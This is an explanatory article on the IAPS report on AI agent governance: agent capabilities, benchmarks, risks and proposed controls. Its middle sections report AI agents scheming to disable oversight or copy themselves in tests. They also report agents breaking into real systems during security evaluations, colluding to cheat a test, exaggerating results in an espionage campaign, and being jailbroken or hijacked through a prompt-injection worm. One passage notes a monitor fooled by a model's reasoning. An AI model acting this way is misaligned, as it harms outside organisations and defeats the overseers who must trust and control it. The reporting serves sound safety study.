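# The IAPS report "AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide" and the agent-filled future it describes

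## What the report is, and how capable it took AI agents to be

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* is a report on how societies might manage AI agents, which are AI systems that can pursue goals in the world by themselves, with little or no instruction about how to do so. Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that published it on 17 April 2025. It was also posted on the preprint server arXiv on 27 May. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with experts, and is meant for readers in government, industry and civil society who are new to the subject.

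Technology companies were then spending heavily on agents, and some of their leaders expected millions or billions of them to be at work within a few years. "AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide" describes a good and a bad version of that future and sorts possible countermeasures into five categories. How urgent these concerns are depends on what agents can do. According to IAPS, agents in early 2025 struggled with tasks that take a person more than an hour, but the length of the tasks they could handle was doubling every few months.

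### What counts as an agent

Agency comes in degrees under this definition. IAPS considers a system more agentic if it can pursue long-range or loosely specified goals in open-ended settings (complexity of goals and environment), act on its surroundings without a person in between (directness of impact), and cope with unforeseen circumstances (adaptability). An image classifier ranks low on all three. Operator, a program that uses a web browser and that OpenAI previewed in January 2025, ranks higher. A system can also rank high on one criterion and low on another. For example, a chatbot that plans an intricate experiment but only prints the plan has a complex goal and very little direct impact.

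The agents the report describes have four components. Suppose, for example, that someone asks an agent to buy a used copy of a certain textbook for under $30, to arrive by Friday.

The request goes to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which directs the agent's decisions. The first component is reasoning and planning, in which the model breaks the job into steps (find sellers, compare prices, check delivery dates, pay) and revises them if a seller has no stock. The model produces only text, so it needs scaffolding, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and a way to carry out plans. In tool use, the scaffolding reads a line of the model's text as a command, opens the web page or fills in the form, and returns the result so the model can write its next command. Part of the agent's memory is the model's context window, the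 limited amount of text it can take in at once, which holds the pages seen so far. The buyer's address and past orders are in an external database that the scaffolding can search. The agent may also work with other agents, handing the price comparison to a sub-agent or bargaining with the seller's agent.

An agent can go wrong each time it goes through this loop. IAPS gives the example of an agent that tries to open a tweet, gets a "403: unauthorized" error and gets stuck. Other agents kept repeating the same steps or accidentally shut down their own process mid-task. On one research problem, agents chose a lightly modified transformer (the standard design of language models) in 84% of attempts, although it suited the problem badly.

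### A table that was already out of date

Language models had been quickly overtaking human experts on question-and-answer tests, but IAPS reported that agents did much worse than people on benchmarks that require action. GAIA consists of everyday assistant questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. People got 92% of them right, and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, people succeeded 78.24% of the time and the best GPT-4 agent 14.41%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from software projects, agents solved 20.8% of the shorter problems, 4.8% of those that take a person one to four hours, and none of those that take longer.

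The table dates from December 2024, but several of its scores are older. The GAIA and WebArena figures come from the 2023 papers that introduced those benchmarks, and developers had since announced much better scores.

| Benchmark | Agent score in the table | Human score | Higher score announced by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15% | 92% | 65% (H2O.ai, December 2024) |
| WebArena | 14.41% | 78.24% | 58.1% (OpenAI's Operator, January 2025) |
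| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% with GPT-4o, 53% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none given | 71.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |

So the table was already out of date when the report was published. It understated the best agents' GAIA scores by a factor of about four, and on WebArena, Microsoft's Magentic-One had already reached roughly 33% in November 2024. The report does include some newer results, citing o3's in the text and adding 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a footnote, but a reader who looked only at the table would have seen what agents could do in 2023.

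The report's general warning about benchmarks has held up better. A benchmark needs clearly scoped problems so that a program can score the answers, but real work often has unclear goals, poor instructions and slow feedback, so scores may overstate an agent's ability to do it. This concern became prominent again in late 2026.

### Why small error rates defeat long plans

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* treats unreliability as central to why companies had not adopted agents more widely. If a plan has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the plan, then the agent succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps and to about 37% after 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it falls to one half only after about 693 steps. A casual user would hardly notice this improvement,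 but it lets the agent complete plans ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real agents can notice and repair a mistake, which makes *p*ⁿ too pessimistic. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened in models that do not reason before answering, whereas the model Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn.

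The formula also assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, and researchers disagree about whether it does. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that it does, which would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, cannot support that conclusion. If half of all tasks were easy and half hard, with a constant risk within each task, nearly all the successes on long tasks would come from the easy half. The average curve would then flatten even though no single task became safer as it went on.

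Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao analysed such runs from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in an older data release. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so *p*ⁿ is best taken as an illustration of why agents do worse on longer tasks, not as a law of agent behaviour.

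### Cost, adoption and two corporate claims

IAPS names performance, cost and reliability as the three factors that drive adoption. Reliability matters separately from performance because a company cannot remove human oversight if the agent succeeds only most of the time. Customer service suited early agents because requests repeat and a customer is always present to object to mistakes.

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which an eight-hour run cost about $123 in computing for an agent and $1,855 for a human expert. The human cost about fifteen times as much, but the quality of the work also differed. Agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours, people were slightly ahead at eight hours, and people scored twice as high as agents at 32 hours. Total spending on agents can also be high even when each run is cheap. Udinmwen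 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

The guide cites a prediction by Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that one billion agents would be in service by the end of its fiscal year 2026, which closed on 31 January 2026. In December 2025 Salesforce reported about 18,500 deals for Agentforce, its agent platform, about 9,500 of them paid. A deal can cover many agents, but these would have had to average about 54,000 each to reach a billion. The market research firm IDC, in a forecast that Microsoft sponsored, predicted 1.3 billion agents worldwide by 2028. There is no census of agents to check such figures against, and any count would depend heavily on whether it included a sub-agent that runs for only ten seconds.

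The guide's main example of agents already at work is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Klarna said its assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time staff with no loss of customer satisfaction. In May 2025, a month after the guide appeared, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant, and by that November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff. Its claim about volume has grown while its claim about quality has weakened, which is roughly what one would expect if reliability is the bottleneck.

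### How fast the limit moved

The seven-month doubling that IAPS quotes comes from METR. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on a range of software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and asked at what length an agent succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation: fit a logistic curve to each agent's results and read off where it crosses 50%. In symbols, with *t* the human time and *p* the chance of success,

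ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

and the horizon is the *t* at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2 to the power α/β. An agent with a one-hour horizon need not work for an hour. The hour is the time a person would take.

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* quotes the doubling rate without projecting it. A one-hour horizon in April 2025 would grow to a little over 7 hours after 20 months if it doubled every seven months, and to about 47 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The faster rate is much closer to what happened. In January 2026 METR re-estimated its trend on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and only 89 since 2024. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked back at a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The older trend implied somewhat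 less than 20 hours by then, and Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the update, which says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, close to the 47 expected at the fast rate. The match depends partly on starting from one hour. That is right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR puts at 60 minutes, but OpenAI released o3, with a horizon of about two hours, the day before the guide appeared. Starting from o3, reaching a week by late 2026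 implies a doubling time of four to five months, still well under seven.

### What the horizon leaves out

Statisticians who have examined the measure closely object more to the individual horizons than to the trend. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

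The human times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "about a week" could mean two days or more than two weeks.

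A more serious doubt is that METR's original suite covered only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI abilities differ greatly from one type of task to another. The November update added work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

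OpenAI's own records are consistent with this. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, was more cautious. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, as Udinmwen reports, and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of about two to four hours or less on OpenAI's actual work, which is less than a tenth of a working week.

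Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes such figures more broadly. At 80% success instead of 50%, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios need some care because the benchmark horizons are reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and were not measured by METR. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. This could matter a great deal, since no agent reaches 80% at any length if a fifth of assignments cannot be done as posed. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, there would probably still be a large gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work, as *AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* had warned.

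On tests of paid work, agents have improved rapidly from a very low base. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The leading agent still falls short of the professional on most projects.

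The guide also includes a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, who predicted that agents would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and the hacking benchmark Cybench by the end of 2026. They thought agents were more likely to reach that score late than early, with delays of up to three years on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and up to eight on RE-Bench. In April 2026, ahead of the forecast date, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

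### The dispute over explosive growth

IAPS notes that if agents became skilled virtual workers, some economists would expect growth rates to rise tenfold, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The argument, which the report takes from Erdil and Besiroglu, is that labour limits growth. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. Agents that could do any job would remove that limit. Firms could spend their profits on chips to run more agents, the stock of effective workers could grow by double-digit percentages a year, and output would follow. Agents that do AI research would add a second feedback loop, since each generation would help to build the next one sooner.

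Critics reply that AI still struggles with physical tasks, that connecting digital systems to physical production is slow, and that progress may stall before agents can do most jobs. Their case could hold even if agents were very capable. Suppose agents did 80% of an economy's work instantly and at no cost, but the other 20%, say construction and nursing, had to grow in proportion to the rest. If every worker moved into those jobs, output could rise fivefold, but after that it would grow only as fast as construction and nursing did. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much work agents will be unable to do and how easily an economy can manage with less of it.

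The evidence so far comes mostly from AI research itself. A heavily redacted METR study of November 2026, mentioned by Newsroom America, suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. OpenAI also reports faster coding and more experiments, but expects overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. These findings are relevant to the second loop, but they offer little evidence about construction or nursing, where the critics expect growth to stall.

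## The two futures it describes and the risks behind them

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* opens with two short stories about a world with billions of working agents. In the first, "Agent-Driven Renaissance", an AI company and local governments offer companion agents to elderly people. Each agent reminds its user to take medication, monitors their health, manages appointments and sets up online meetings with relatives or volunteers. It also remembers what the user says about their life, so they can reminisce together. A global scheme gives almost everyone access to agents, which help people claim benefits, tutor them, speed up research in medicine and materials, and mediate arguments in online forums.

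This world still has scammers, who buy "jailbroken" agents (agents with their safeguards disabled) on a black market, but their targets have agents that recognise the scams. Agents do business over an "agent-net", a layer of systems and protocols on top of the internet. Only agents with a unique ID may use certain financial trading platforms. Software logs and summarises what agents do, so users, regulators and deployers (the organisations that put agents into use) can spot anything unusual.

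"Agents Run Amok" begins with a group of forgotten agents whose developers no longer update or oversee them. They were assigned years earlier to maintain companies, and they still maintain thousands of shell corporations. They start bidding on whatever looks cheap, including foreclosed homes, abandoned strip malls, warehouses, and plots of land in small American towns. Prices rise and the buildings stay empty. Meanwhile, a network of criminal agents has moved from phishing to ransomware, locking hospitals' medical records and hijacking the systems that control patient care equipment. Payment companies have trouble telling people from agents. The police often cannot shut down an agent that they know is breaking the law, and companies that use few agents fall behind those that use many.

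Agents are about equally capable in both worlds, and criminals use them in both. The difference is that governments, companies and civil society prepared for agents in the first world and did little in the second. IAPS calls neither future the most likely and expects most possible futures to fall between them. It also acknowledges that the stories leave out geopolitics and the ways agents might change government itself. The two stories are an incomplete argument for preparation, because the first simply assumes that IDs, logs and defensive agents would work with billions of agents in use.

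The risks depend on both an agent's abilities and its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. The same model can do more damage with access to a bank account than without it. IAPS sorts the possible harms into malicious use, accidents and loss of control, security risks, and other systemic risks.

### Malicious use

A chatbot can explain how to carry out a cyberattack, but its user still needs the skill to follow each step and handle failures. An agent can take the steps itself, from finding a weakness to stealing the data. Attackers need less skill and labour, so more people can mount a serious attack. IAPS sees similar dangers in disinformation campaigns and in research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards offer limited protection, since researchers have already jailbroken agents into carrying out malicious tasks such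 as creating fake passports.

Seven months after the guide appeared, Anthropic disclosed a real case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved key steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

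The 80 to 90% figure measures the agent's share of the work, not how much harm it added. A state could have staffed the same campaign with human hackers, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The agent also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. The same unreliability slowed companies' adoption of agents.

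Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they did. In another case, criminals used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only the misuse of its own models, so the cases are better evidence that the method has spread than of how common it is.

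A later IAPS report, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), explores this strand of risk further. It considers agents that could run whole hacking campaigns without meaningful human direction. To meet the threshold given in *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on the report, an agent must be able to do what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. If current trends continue, such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade.

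Ee and colleagues single out two unlikely but very serious outcomes: a state could mistake an agent's intrusion for an attack on its nuclear command systems, or there could be a lasting loss of control over the agents. An agent built to survive in a network where defenders are constantly trying to remove it would have many of the abilities it needs to resist its own operators. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a second IAPS report, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues warn that attacks by agents will be far harder to detect than traditional ones.

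### Accidents and loss of control

Some accidents are ordinary errors. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his tickets, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. IAPS also cites the death in 2022 of a Tesla employee whose car crashed on a mountain road while he was using its Full Self-Driving feature. More reliable agents make fewer such errors, but even a rare one can be disastrous if the agent is running something important.

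Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It could happen gradually, as in "Agents Run Amok". A company might let agents handle its regulatory compliance, then its finances, then its budget allocation, saving money at each step. As the employees who used to do this work leave or lose their skills, going back becomes expensive, especially if competitors do not go back too. If the agents' decisions later turn out to be harming society, the agents may be too deeply embedded to remove, even if none of them ever disobeyed anyone.

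Agents might also take control by copying themselves, which researchers call rogue replication. An agent would buy or steal computing power, use it to run copies of itself, and evade attempts to shut it down. The result would resemble a computer worm spread across many machines, but it could do a wider range of things and would be harder to stop. IAPS points to early signs of some of these abilities. In tests by Apollo Research, several leading models schemed when told to pursue a goal strongly, for example by trying to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere.

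Some people find loss of control implausible. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, attributes the story of a malign superintelligence to AI evangelists who need to believe that they can build something so clever. IAPS agrees that loss of control seemed unlikely with the agents of early 2025, but replies that governments at the AI Seoul Summit recognised the relevant abilities as posing "severe risks", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already monitor them. This is a good reason to keep watch, since monitoring can give early warning even of an unlikely disaster. It is weaker evidence that the disaster will happen, because governments and companies can be wrong about the future and AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

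### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth on 9 September. In each case, Claude had to find hidden text on a fictional target's computer. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

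Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

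At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The models had bad information, and the real systems looked to them like part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this milder interpretation, partly because of an experiment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

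Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when the researchers reran that part of the incident. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, although behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

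Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. However, one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. The four cases exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that test too, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

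In the incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, pooled their efforts and broke into both OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were mainly trying to cheat on a test. An OpenAI team had seen some of this communication in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not see its significance. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

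These incidents were not loss of control in the sense IAPS uses, because people could stop the agents once they noticed. The agents were pursuing test results, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake. But the incidents do show that agents can escape a test environment and cooperate without permission. They provide little evidence about gradual delegation, which requires no break-in.

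### Security risks

Agents can also be attacked through their tools, their memory and their contact with other agents. An attacker who intercepts the traffic between an agent and a tool may be able to change what the agent does, and one who alters the agent's memory may be able to pass as an authorised user. Because an agent can run code and reach other machines, these attacks can do more harm than causing a bad answer.

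Attacks can also spread between agents that communicate. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm that targets AI email assistants through an instruction hidden in a message. An assistant that processes the message follows the instruction and copies it into its own messages, so one compromised agent can infect many others without their owners doing anything wrong.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the best picture of how agents cope with such pressure. They gave a small group of agents email accounts, persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly,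 but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it.

In the oddest failure, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup with the researcher's approval. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to set up the agent's email again.

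Shapira and colleagues counted at least ten significant security breaches. They wanted to find out what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it would. Some of their attacks failed. For example, agents refused to help fake the sender of an email. The agents could schedule work for themselves, but they rarely did so without detailed instructions and usually asked people what to do next. This dependence makes them poor candidates for rogue replication, though strangers still misused them.

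Some of these agents also had access to Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in early 2026. The agent that had wiped its email posted about the episode there, and another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Moltbook looks like an early version of the internet in "Agents Run Amok", where most interactions are between agents. But the number of registrations does not measure how many agents acted independently, and in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, people initiated most of what the agents did.

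### Systemic risks

Some harms, such as unemployment, would appear only once agents were in use across society. If agents can do a job more cheaply than people, employers will have reason to replace their staff, and income will shift from workers to the agents' owners.

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI has begun to reduce employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests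 that something other than AI is at least partly responsible. A job can be exposed to AI without an agent replacing the worker, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the mass unemployment that the IAPS report describes.

Agents could also concentrate power. If much of the economy runs on them, the developers, executives and investors who control them (a "coding elite") may gain political influence that nobody can check. Political leaders could benefit too. They normally need the support of part of the population, including police and bureaucrats. If agents can do the surveillance, censorship and repression, leaders need fewer of those people and have less reason to keep them satisfied.

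A less obvious danger is "hyperswitching", an idea that IAPS takes from a 2019 paper by Van Loo. If millions of people let assistants choose their bank or energy supplier, the assistants would all move their users at about the same time when one company became slightly cheaper. Each customer would gain a little, but the company they left could lose so much business that it failed, as in a bank run. The ease of switching, which normally makes markets work better, causes the problem.

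*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines a similar chain of events on a larger scale. After a minor fault at a big internet company in 2028, its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock them out. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. All this happens even though every agent does its job. The scenario is fictional, but the "flash crash" of 2010 is a partial precedent. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so the crash shows that such cascades can happen, but not how likely they are among agents.

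Making each agent safer would not be enough to prevent a cascade like this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why by distinguishing three settings. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change or stop any of them. If several companies share a platform, each controls only its own agents and has to rely on common rules for the rest. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and a failure can arise between agents whose owners have never heard of each other.

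## Measures that act on agents and the systems around them

IAPS uses the term "agent intervention" for any measure meant to prevent, reduce or manage the risks of agents. It sorts these measures into five categories by intended outcome. Four of them act on agents themselves or on the systems around them, while the fifth, societal integration, works mostly through laws and institutions.

| Category | Intended outcome | Examples |
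|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The agent acts as its principal would want | Matching the user's attitude to risk, alignment tests |
| Control | The agent stays within set limits | Undoing actions, shutdown, restricted tools |
| Visibility | People can see and understand what agents do | Agent IDs, activity logs |
| Security and robustness | The agent withstands attacks and unfamiliar conditions | Access control, sandboxing |
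| Societal integration | Institutions adapt to agents in the long run | Liability rules, schemes for equal access |

Measures can also be sorted by where they apply. In the earlier example of an agent that buys a textbook for under $30, the developer can train the model to avoid sellers that look fraudulent (the model layer). The deployer can write a $30 spending cap into the scaffolding (the system layer). A payment company can refuse any purchase by an agent that does not identify itself (the ecosystem layer).

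### Alignment

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment measures are meant to make the agent follow its principal's values, intentions and interests, and to give people good reason to trust that it does. Developers do most of this work because it happens during training. But if a developer publishes the model, users can undo the work by training the model further.

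Leading companies mainly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings as a reward signal to make highly rated answers more likely. This works best if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone can judge a chatbot's paragraph in a minute, but an agent may take thousands of steps to produce a large piece of software, and a rater who cannot check them all may reward work that only looks right. IAPS also cites evidence that models trained to refuse harmful requests in a chat window often carry them out when they run as browser agents. A more capable agent might even learn to avoid triggering a safety mechanism that blocks its goal.

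One proposed measure is to align an agent's attitude to risk with its user's. In a hypothetical example, a freelance designer called John starts using an AI financial adviser, FinanceBuddy, which first asks about his goals, experience and feelings about volatile markets. John is moderately conservative, so when the stock market booms, FinanceBuddy offers him mostly stable investments and a small share of riskier ones.

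To see why this is a matter of alignment, suppose one investment is certain to gain 3% and another is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 15%. The second gains 7.5% on average, so an agent that maximises average returns would always pick it. John might reasonably prefer the first, and the agent could not learn that by getting better at forecasting. But a questionnaire is a weak guide to how he will feel after losing money. It is also not obvious that an agent should copy a reckless user, especially with other people's money at stake. IAPS allows for matching the developer's attitude to risk instead of the user's, but does not settle which should prevail.

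Aligning each agent separately may not be enough if they have to work together. IAPS illustrates this with an experiment from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A second model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. They failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), but in only two without the special training. IAPS misreports this result as two self-driving cars, both programmed to drive safely but following American and Indian rules, crashing in 77.5% of simulations, although the experiment did not simulate crashes.

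The experiment shows that two agents can follow sensible rules and still get in each other's way. It is weak evidence of how often real cars would, because the researchers chose rules that conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. If one car can announce which way it will move, the other can adjust, but the problem is harder to solve when there is no time to communicate.

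### Control

Control measures limit what an agent can do regardless of its tendencies, so they should still help if alignment fails or an attacker takes over. Deployers have to build many of these limits into their systems, and service providers such as banks can refuse an agent's requests. Control is more necessary for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can send money rather than only recommend a payment. It is also easier in one respect, because every tool an agent uses is a point at which someone can stop it.

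One idea is to make agents' actions reversible, much as banks void fraudulent payments. This requires a way to undo an action and a way for people to request that, so the companies on the receiving end have to cooperate. Reversal works much better for purchases than for disclosures, because recipients can't be made to forget what they learn, such as the Social Security number an agent revealed in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

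A simpler measure is a time limit, which stops an agent after a set period or number of actions. It would have stopped the forgotten agents in "Agents Run Amok" that kept buying property for years. But stopping an agent abruptly can be dangerous if other systems depend on it, so IAPS also proposes orderly shutdown, in which the agent first finishes or hands over essential work.

The report illustrates this with Sentinel, an imaginary agent that moderates an online forum. During a heated argument about a new law, Sentinel starts to mistake legitimate posts for extremism. Its internal checks detect that it is flagging far more posts than usual, even though user reports have not increased. It stops removing posts, continues to observe the forum, and sends a summary to the human moderators, who correct the problem and restart Sentinel.

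Sentinel is a convenient case because the agent detects its own mistake. If its users had been reporting the same posts out of political hostility, the two numbers would have risen together and the alarm would not have gone off. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could not be trusted to run the check. A separate program that the agent cannot change would be safer, though it could still miss errors nobody had thought to measure.

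Deployers can also restrict an agent's tools, for example by denying it access to bank accounts, the command line or other agents. But harmless permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read confidential files and write to clients can leak a secret without exceeding either permission. IAPS also lists control protocols, which are procedures for using an agent safely even if it might be trying to deceive its operators.

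Some of these controls are already common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

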